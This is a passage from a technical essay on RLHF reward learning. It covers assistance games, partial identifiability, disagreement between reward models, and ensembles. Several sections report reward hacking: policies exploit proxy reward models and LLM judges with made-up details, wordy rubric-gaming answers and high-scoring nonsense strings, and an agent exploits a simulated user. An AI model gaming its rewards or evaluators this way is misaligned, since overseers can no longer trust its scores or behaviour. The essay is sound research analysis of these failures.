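In all these methods, the policy still treats its current reward as the thing to maximise. In an assistance game, learning what a person wants and acting on it are one process. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it observes the person. The robot chooses its policy to maximise

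$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where s is the state of the world, the two a's are the person's and the robot's actions, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The person's feedback is evidence about the reward, so the robot gains nothing by earning praise for bad work. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as a special case in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

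In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples may conclude that the person strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, because those two items are worth only 0.02 less and they lead the robot to make 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more.

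A robot's uncertainty about the reward doesn't protect the person once the robot stops learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot which will receive no more information should maximise the average of the possible rewards. If r = a and r = s are equally likely, that average is 5 for both (5, 5) and (0, 10), the same as when developers average an ensemble. If the robot can ask which function is right, a truthful answer would let it give the best response under that function, worth 10, so asking is worthwhile whenever it reduces the reward by less than 5.

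*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that lists several things a user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning task with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often acted without asking first.

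Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, with at most about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. With ordinary PPO, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

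With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others itself. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, which is hard to apply to a task where a single move means little.

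The result shows that planning under this kind of uncertainty is feasible, but the rest of the problem is easy in Minecraft because the researchers had a data set of houses and an exact measure of progress towards each one. For chatbots, they suggest that one language model could play the user and another could judge whether the task was complete. That judgement would then be a proxy reward, which the assistant could learn to exploit.

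Agents can exploit the simulated user too. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the cooperative simulator responded by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The set of possible goals may also be wrong from the start. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a utility function and are uncertain only about which one. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by letting the assistant add and revise goals, written in ordinary language, during a conversation.

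### Where asking people falls short

Collecting fresh judgements throughout training takes time and money. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. They therefore thought that further savings on labels would soon bring little benefit. But an expert can take much longer to judge two long technical answers than the few seconds needed to compare two short game clips.

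People also can't correct errors that they don't notice. In the game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues' agent did not learn to beat the first level from real human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. When a program supplied accurate comparisons instead, the agent eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the true score. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers rated them very highly, possibly because the labellers relied on simple rules of thumb. If raters prefer (0, 10) because they can't check its accuracy, each new round of comparisons makes the reward model more confident in the wrong function.

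Raters may never see rare failures. Each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds included 2,000 responses. If one in 10,000 of a policy's responses is dangerous, a sample of that size has only an 18% chance of containing at least one.

Finally, feedback arrives after the policy has acted. During training this usually does no harm, because nobody relies on the responses. But an agent that learns while it handles someone's money or medical treatment may do damage that no later comparison can undo. The reward model also stays fixed between updates, so the policy can over-optimise within a single round. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain by revising an incomplete proxy, but their result assumes that the robot moves slowly between revisions. Collecting new preferences therefore also depends on limiting the optimisation in each round.

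## How much do preference data leave undecided?

Limiting the optimisation, combining several reward functions and collecting new comparisons all have drawbacks. They are worthwhile only if the reward functions that fit the preference data differ in a way that matters. There are always many such functions, but if they all lead to the same behaviour, a developer can use any of them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a precise test. Let f(R) be the data that people would provide if R were their true reward function, and let g(R) be whatever developers want to compute from it, such as the optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

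$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

so that any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same policy.

In the accuracy and reassurance example, f(R) is the set of choice probabilities for (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and g(R) is the best response with a + s at most 10. The functions r = a and r = a + 100 pass the test because both fit the data and have their optimum at (10, 0). The functions r = a and r = s fail it because, although they fit the same data, the first has its optimum at (10, 0) and the second at (0, 10). The result also depends on what developers want to compute, since either r = a or r = s would work if they only wanted to rank responses in which a = s.

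### Harmless and harmful differences

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is optimal. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change it either if the aim is only to maximise the score, but with a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight β.

For agents that act over several steps, potential shaping is a larger family of harmless changes. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ, as before, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one state has a potential of 10, while all others have 0. The agent gets 9 extra points for entering that state. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which counts for only 9 because it comes one step later, so the gain and loss cancel. If it stays, it loses 1 point per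 step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. An agent that starts in the state loses 10 whatever it does next.

Potential shaping therefore changes the total reward only by an amount that depends on where the agent starts. A chatbot starts from the prompt, so adding a constant to the reward for each prompt is a special case of potential shaping. The stepping stone described earlier was harmful because the agent collected the bonus at every moment without losing it later.

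The harmful differences between reward functions that fit the data involve steps that nobody has compared. Skalse and colleagues use the term "mask" for cases where the reward can take any value on some set of steps. A mask is harmless if no policy can take those steps. Otherwise, one reward function that fits the data may make them the best option available and another the worst. The lava in *Inverse Reward Design* is an example of both cases, because its reward made no difference on the training map but mattered on the test map.

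### What unlimited comparisons would settle

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for different kinds of comparison, assuming people compare every possible pair of behaviours as many times as developers like. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, and a fragment is a piece of one.

| What people compare | Rater's errors | What remains free | Is the optimal policy fixed? |
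|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Bradley–Terry | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Potential shaping, rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories | None | Potential shaping, scale, rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Fragments or whole trajectories | None | In some environments, almost everything but the order | Not always |

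A rater who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who never does. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action, which leads to outcome B, or a risky one, which leads to A or C with equal probability. A perfect rater always prefers A to B and B to C. Scores of 3, 2 and 0.5 for A, B and C fit those choices and make the safe action better, with a score of 2 against an average of 1.75. Scores of 10, 2 and 0.5 fit just as well but make the risky action better, with an average of 5.25. A rater whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose A over B 73% of the time under the first set of scores and 99.97% of the time under the second, so enough repeated comparisons reveal the size of the gap.

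When a chatbot gives one response and chance plays no part, a ranking of the possible responses identifies the best one. But a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on how much the responses differ in reward, so even perfectly accurate comparisons would not be enough to determine it.

These theorems support using a single reward model. With unlimited comparisons of the right kind, infinitely many reward functions still fit the data, but they all have the same optimal policy. If RLHF is dangerous, the danger must come from the ways real training violates the theorems' assumptions.

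Real data sets are finite, and most pairs in them have only one vote. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. Each prompt has about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token answers, but a data set of 300,000 comparisons includes at most 600,000 responses. Aouad and colleagues' bound depends on this limit.

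Poor coverage is worse than a small data set, because collecting more of the same data doesn't fix it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a choice between two short answers does not determine how the same rater would compare two longer ones. If one comparison in 1,000 involves responses in which accuracy and reassurance differ, a million comparisons determine the trade-off between the two about as precisely as 1,000 comparisons that all involve such responses.

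The environment may also change after training. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability in training. Rewards of 1 for X and −1 for Y average 0, and so do rewards of −99 and 99. If X later happens 60% of the time, the first pair averages 0.2 and the second −19.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data determine only the average reward of each action, reward functions consistent with the data can assign any value to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

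This is a serious problem for systems that learn by watching an expert, because the expert's best action depends only on those averages. RLHF is less vulnerable because people can compare X with Y directly, but it can't cover steps that were impossible in training. If developers later let a chatbot send emails, comparisons of its earlier conversations contain no direct evidence about which emails it should send.

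Finally, the assumed model of the rater may be wrong. Suppose three responses have true scores of 6, 3 and 0, and raters answer at random 10% of the time. They choose the better response in about 91% of comparisons with a gap of 3 and 95% of those with a gap of 6. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply gaps of 2.3 and 2.9. But the larger gap should equal the sum of the two smaller ones, 4.6, so no set of scores fits the data, however many comparisons people provide. Christiano and colleagues included random answers in their model, but developers have to know the error rate to correct for it.

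Disagreement between raters causes a more damaging mistake. Suppose half of them care only about accuracy and half only about reassurance. When they compare any two responses on the limit a + s = 10, each half prefers a different one, and the votes split evenly. The reward model then gives (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) the same score, just as it would if everyone found them equally good, even though half the raters would hate (10, 0) and the other half would hate (0, 10). *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues more generally that a model fitted to pooled votes can't distinguish agreement from an even split, and that this leaves policies with more errors to exploit.

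### Ten reward models and one question

The theory explains when reward functions consistent with the same preference data can differ, but researchers have to measure how much trained reward models differ. In a 2025 experiment, Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every one-token answer to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is.

The smallest model, built on Google's Gemma, gave high scores to "love" and to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another small model from the same developer, built on Meta's Llama, scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code rather than to slurs and words for violence.

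To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where volunteers choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The site had about 7,500 items and 1.8 million comparisons. On average, two reward models ordered a pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, but a reward model's order matched the volunteers' for only about 65% of pairs. "Unconditional love" ranked first for five of the models, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

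Since the models agreed with one another more than with people, agreement between models is a poor guide to whether they are right. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the volunteers saw pictures, answered a different question and weren't a representative sample. But some of the gaps are hard to explain by these differences, such as the one for "Black people", which the volunteers ranked about 200th and the models ranked 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that mentions of minority groups are too common in the rejected responses that developers use to teach models to be harmless.

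Other biases were also common to many of the models:

- The bias towards common words held in eight of the ten models for "the worst thing ever", even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative the words were.
- Scores for "the best thing" and "the worst thing" were not opposites. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both.
- The models matched the volunteers' order better among the top 100 items than among the bottom 100. Raters usually choose the better response, and the researchers suggest that this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart.

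They also ran an automated search for answers of several tokens that score highly under the smallest model. For the original question, the search found the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks, which scored 9.4, compared with about 4.6 for the best single token. When the researchers asked for the best thing ever without the one-word limit, a string ending in "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" scored 9.7. The sentiment is still friendly but the text is nonsense, so the sensible one-word results don't carry over fully to longer answers. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best possible answer, and a KL penalty would make such strings unlikely.

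### The same comparisons, different starting models

The ten models did not all share the same training data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by training their own reward models with identical comparisons and settings. They started from two small chat models, one from the Llama family and one from Gemma. They then measured how each reward model ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "ability", and words for relationships, such as "family" and "friendship".

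The Llama reward model ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma model did, and the relationship words lower. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In other runs, the two models came close together only after about 100,000 comparisons or more. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, ranked the relationship words even higher than the Gemma model did, and still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

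The difference comes from the models' original training on text. Christian and colleagues used the formula behind direct preference optimisation to work out which reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama one. They weighted each token's reward by the average of the two models' probabilities, so that tokens neither model would produce didn't dominate. Under this reward, the best answer to the "greatest thing" question was "Freedom" and the worst, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love".

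Preference data evidently leave some values undecided, so these depend on the starting model. The experiment doesn't show that this matters much, though, because people also disagree about love and freedom, and few users would mind either answer.

Wang and colleagues found a difference that clearly matters. They trained two reward models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama, using comparisons from a single pool. Both predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. The researchers then trained policies against each reward model and asked the policies 300 factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist.

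| Policy | Reward model | Made up details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | none yet | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model made things up almost every time. Those trained on the Llama one mostly stopped doing so, but they also stopped answering ordinary questions and often explained how to look up the answer instead. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details and the Llama one to signs of diligence, but neither checked facts.

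This is the best evidence here that equally accurate reward models can lead to very different behaviour, and that both can be wrong. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity in one data set, because the researchers gave the Qwen model 3,000 comparisons and the Llama model 20,000 to match their accuracy. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data.

### Ten heads on one network

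Chance affects the result even when the starting model and the data are the same. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured this in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 comparisons. Then they froze the network and trained ten output layers, or heads, on the same data. Each head uses its own weights to turn the same 2,048 features of a response into a score.

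The researchers calculated how much the ten scores for each preferred response varied in four standard sets of test comparisons. The variance ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in every set, which corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 2 points. This is a large disagreement, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts that when two responses differ by 2 points, people choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

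Some of the variation in reward between heads could have been harmless, since heads that differ only by a constant rank responses the same way. To check, the researchers calculated the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses under each head, which removes any constant. These differences also varied considerably between heads.

That rules out constants but not differences in scale. If one head's scores are all twice another's, the gaps between scores differ, but both heads rank every pair the same way. The share of pairs that the heads rank in opposite orders would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from the variance.

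The short training is another reason for caution, because some of the disagreement may be left over from the heads' random starting weights and might have disappeared with longer training. The heads trained for about 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so each weight could move by only about 0.01 to 0.02. Random starting weights for a layer of this size are often about as large. On the other hand, ten separately trained networks could also differ in which features they extract from a response, which heads on a shared network can't.

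### What would settle the question

How serious the ambiguity is depends on how quickly disagreement shrinks with more data, larger models and wider coverage. The existing evidence is patchy, and Christian and colleagues call for scaling laws for data and model size.

More preference data seems to reduce the differences between reward models. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed as the number of comparisons grew, though the gap with Qwen did not close. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed greatly. Their training method was designed to preserve each original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

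More data may not help with every kind of error. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for small wording changes that reverse a reward model's preference without changing what the responses mean. The method finds the words that affect the score most, has a language model replace them with close equivalents, and repeats until the preference flips. In one example, a user says getting drunk feels good. The better answer suggests breathing exercises, and the other merely approves of the drinking. After both answers were reworded, the reward model preferred the one that approved.

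The paper attributes these reversals to reward models relying on features that predict the choices in the training data but fail easily elsewhere. If so, more comparisons of the same kind would keep reinforcing that reliance. However, an adversarial search proves only that such reversals exist, and ordinary training may rarely encounter them.

Evidence from chat models suggests that larger models agree less, although they might be expected to agree more because they all learn from similar text and should understand it better. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in 21 combinations, and the gap between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size. But this is one question about values, and the comparison used the chat models' probabilities, not reward models trained on the same preferences. The reward models in the controlled experiments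 had only 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Coverage is the least studied of the three, but in theory it matters most, because more comparisons reduce error only in the trade-offs they cover.

In the test proposed earlier, reward models that differ only in their random seeds score the responses of a policy trained hard against one of them. Repeating this test with different numbers of comparisons, network sizes and ranges of compared responses would be decisive. If adding comparisons reduces disagreement about the optimised responses as quickly as disagreement about ordinary ones, more data will solve most of the problem. If disagreement about the optimised responses levels off while held-out accuracy keeps improving, developers need different data. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different seeds come closest to this design.

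## Do policies trained on one reward model fail under others?

Optimisation can turn a small difference between two reward models into a large difference between two policies. Suppose the models agree about everything except one response, which the first scores 0.5 higher. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of that response are e^(0.5/β) times as high for a policy trained on the first model as for one trained on the second, where β is the KL weight. That factor is 1.6 when β is 1, but 148 when β is 0.1, which is enough to raise the response's probability from one in a thousand to about one in eight. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact expression for the true reward lost by training a policy on a flawed proxy, and it contains the same exponential.

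A second reward model can expose the errors of the first, and combining several should cancel many of them, but only if the models make different mistakes.

### Twenty-five equally accurate reward models

In the most direct test, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

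On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models were right 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. For the assistant task, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points. The researchers ask whether the models are nevertheless underspecified, meaning that they do equally well on test data similar to their training data but behave differently on other data.

They first used best-of-n, picking a summary with each reward model and then scoring it with the others. These are the average results for the largest models.

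| Summaries to choose from (n) | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Two models with different pretraining choose the same summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

Given 16 summaries to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining pick different ones more than half the time, but the models that would have chosen differently still score the winner highly. At n = 64 summaries, the gain is 2.21 points when measured by the model that chose and 1.68 points, or 76% as much, when measured by models with different pretraining. The share is also 76% at n = 2, so up to n = 64 the gap grows only in proportion to the gain. Independent errors would produce the same pattern,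 and they slow improvement without reversing it.

At n = 64, the gain measured with a second reward model that shares the first one's pretraining is 89% of the gain measured with the first. A developer who checks a reward model against another fine-tuned from the same network will therefore be too optimistic. Using larger reward models doesn't close the gap either. When the two models have different pretraining, the share is about 80% at the smallest size and 74% at the middle one.

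Best-of-64 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the original policy. Reinforcement learning optimises much further, and the reward models disagree more as it does. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and had pairs of reward models rank them. The rankings agreed less and less as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two models had different pretraining. Part of this fall may be harmless, because if training makes the five summaries more alike, there is less real difference to rank and small errors decide the order.

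Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had already run a simpler test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They then trained policies against one model, with a KL penalty too weak to matter much, and scored the results with the other. The two models agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust, across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

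A gap between two scores does not by itself show failure, since the second score can still be above its starting level. Bai and colleagues did find that policies trained against small reward models ended up doing badly when the 52-billion-parameter model judged them. They called the split-data experiments inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two models had the same pretraining data, which probably made the gap look too small.

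### What an ensemble of five recovers

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared a single reward model with two kinds of five-model ensemble, one whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed and one whose members also differ in their pretraining seed. To give the models a common zero point, they added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

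A larger T5 reward model evaluated the outputs. In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, it scored the selected summary above one from the base policy 85.3% of the time when selection used a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the pretraining ensemble. In best-of-32 on the assistant task, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, respectively.

These gains are real but modest, and a larger single model can match them. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining reached 85.0% on summaries, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model, though together the five have more parameters. Combining the scores cautiously made little difference. At the largest size, taking the mean score gave 90.0% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%, although the cautious rules did slightly better for the smallest models. Most of the benefit therefore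 seems to come from averaging out independent errors, as it probably did in the experiments by Coste and colleagues with clean labels.

Ensembles help more when policies are optimised heavily against weak reward models. This table gives the larger model's score for assistant policies trained by reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

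| KL weight | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, all three score about the same. As the penalty weakens, the single model's score peaks first and then collapses, and the fine-tuning ensemble's score later does the same. The pretraining ensemble allows more optimisation and reaches a higher peak, but its score is also falling by the last row. Scores did not collapse with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Even at a penalty weight of 0.01, a single one led to a score of 2.25, slightly below its best of 2.32.

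That reassuring result depends on the judge, however, because the larger T5 model had been trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the comparisons, to judge the responses. Ensembles still beat single models, but there was more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. The T5 judgements had evidently understated the decline because the T5 model shared errors with the reward models.

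### Errors that the members share

To find out what the ensembles had missed, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policies' responses with the preference data, and found several large shifts that no ensemble prevented:

- About 8% of the assistant responses in the data were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected ones. After training, the share was about 50% for three of the five members' policies and for the ensemble's.
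- Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. In the data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency went the other way. They became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says little has little to get wrong.

The researchers did not ask people whether each of these changes made the responses worse, and some readers like lists. But the data contained no sign that raters preferred lists or wanted summaries twice as long.

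To explain why the models don't disagree more about such unusual responses, Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work on ensembles of neural networks, which found that disagreement between members is a good guide to uncertainty on close calls but understates it far from the training data. For example, suppose raters slightly preferred longer summaries among the lengths they saw, and five reward models learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per unit of length. At one unit, their scores run from 0.8 to 1.2. At ten units, they run from 8 to 12, so the spread is ten times as wide, but the minimum has also risen from 0.8 to 8. The mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation all keep rising with length. The mean minus half the variance stops rising only at 50 units. If people's real preference peaks at three units, all these rules lead the policy far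 past it.

The models don't need to share a network for this, because the data they all learn from slightly favours length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always choosing the longer response matches only about 57% of people's choices in two large collections of chatbot comparisons, where a coin toss would match 50%.

Shared pretraining makes the problem worse, as researchers had suspected before the Google experiment. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from a single language model, giving each member different starting weights in the last layer and a different random subset of the comparisons. They chose which summaries humans would label based on how much the members disagreed, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

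Gleave and Irving measured how well an ensemble's disagreement about a comparison tracked its actual error, treating the predictions of a separate model trained on all the human comparisons as the truth. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. They concluded that staying close to a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons, but also makes the members of an ensemble too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty. They recommended pretraining several language models, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did. Gleave and Irving's experiment used ordinary summaries, though, not the output of a heavily optimised policy.

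### Why comparing scores can't expose a shared error

No cleverer way of combining the scores would solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a short proof. Write each model's score for a response as its true quality plus that model's error:

$$r_j = q + e_j$$

If the true quality of a response were higher by any amount h and every model's error were lower by the same h, all the scores would stay the same, and so would their mean, their spread and anything else computed from them. For example, suppose five models all score a long summary two points above a short one. The long summary might really be two points better, or the two might be equally good and all five models might overrate the long one by two points because of its length. The scores are identical in both cases, so only information from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

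Partly shared errors limit an ensemble in a way that is easy to calculate. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

If reward models have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, five of them are equivalent to 1.7 independent models, and adding more never raises this above two. Afrin and Shihab measured four real reward models as equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

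Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy for the average of all the reward models the fitting process could have produced. If that average equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble eliminates the loss from proxy error. But if every model is biased in the same direction, the average is biased too, and even an infinite ensemble does no better than a single model with exactly the average's bias.

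Disagreement between reward models can still help identify responses for people to check. When two models with the same zero point and unit score a response very differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Wang and colleagues used disagreement in this way to target their audits. But *Judging the Judges* (2026), which combines several language models as judges during training, warns that dropping the responses on which they disagree most could remove cases where one judge correctly flagged a safety problem that the others missed.

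### Newer models and judges

Reward models have become much more accurate since 2023. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best ones now match people's recorded preferences 94% of the time on one standard benchmark and 84% on its harder successor. The paper argues that this accuracy doesn't make them safe to optimise against, because they still give different scores to equally good responses, and a policy can learn to exploit the pattern in those differences.

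Many developers now replace or supplement a fitted reward model with a language model that judges responses directly. Experiments with these judges test whether gains under one scorer also appear under others, but they don't measure ambiguity in preference data, because the judges are not fitted to one set of comparisons.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model, the training judge, decided which criteria the policy's answer met. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were not used in training, checked the same decisions. The researchers counted how many of the criteria that the policy newly met according to the training judge were rejected by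 all three stronger models.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy had lost a quarter of its improvement by the end of training. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. With the strong judge, most of the gains carried over to the panel's score.

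When scoring with the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained under the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class preferred the original on 78.4% when they had no rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to things it should avoid. The three judges came from different companies but shared the error because it was in the instructions they had all received. The panel is an imperfect reference, but on single criteria it agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

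*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar result for clinical consultations. Without a rubric, judges from two model families both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. A judge from the same family as the training reward found a smaller loss, just as T5 models with the same pretraining did. However, the two judges disagreed about scientific questions, and both preferred the trained policy for dialogue and writing.

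Ensembles of current models have the same limit as those of 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found ways of writing that all the judges scored highly.

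Afrin and Shihab found a small benefit from combining reward models under much milder optimisation. They used up to five reward models to choose among a very weak model's 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. Choosing by the average score of all five gave a correct solution for 10% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model, a difference within the margin of error. A perfect judge would have reached 37%. Compared with the average single reward model, using all five raised success by 2.8 percentage points. No rule for combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean.

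Drawing the members from different companies should make their errors less alike, but this advantage may be shrinking. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also substantially higher between more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore have more of their remaining mistakes in common.

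None of these newer experiments repeats the 25-model design on a current language model. They compare judges that differ in size, training data and developer, so they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from chance in pretraining. Their overall results still match the earlier pattern. Gains under a weak scorer often fail to transfer. Using a stronger scorer or a more varied ensemble reduces this problem, but some errors get past every member of the ensemble.

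### Finding what the members miss

Comparing reward models with one another does not reveal the errors they share, but other checks can. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors by counting lists and measuring lengths, which requires only the preference data and the policy's responses. They recommend methods that account for how far a response lies from the data. The KL penalty does this only roughly, but it still worked well alongside ensembles in their experiments.

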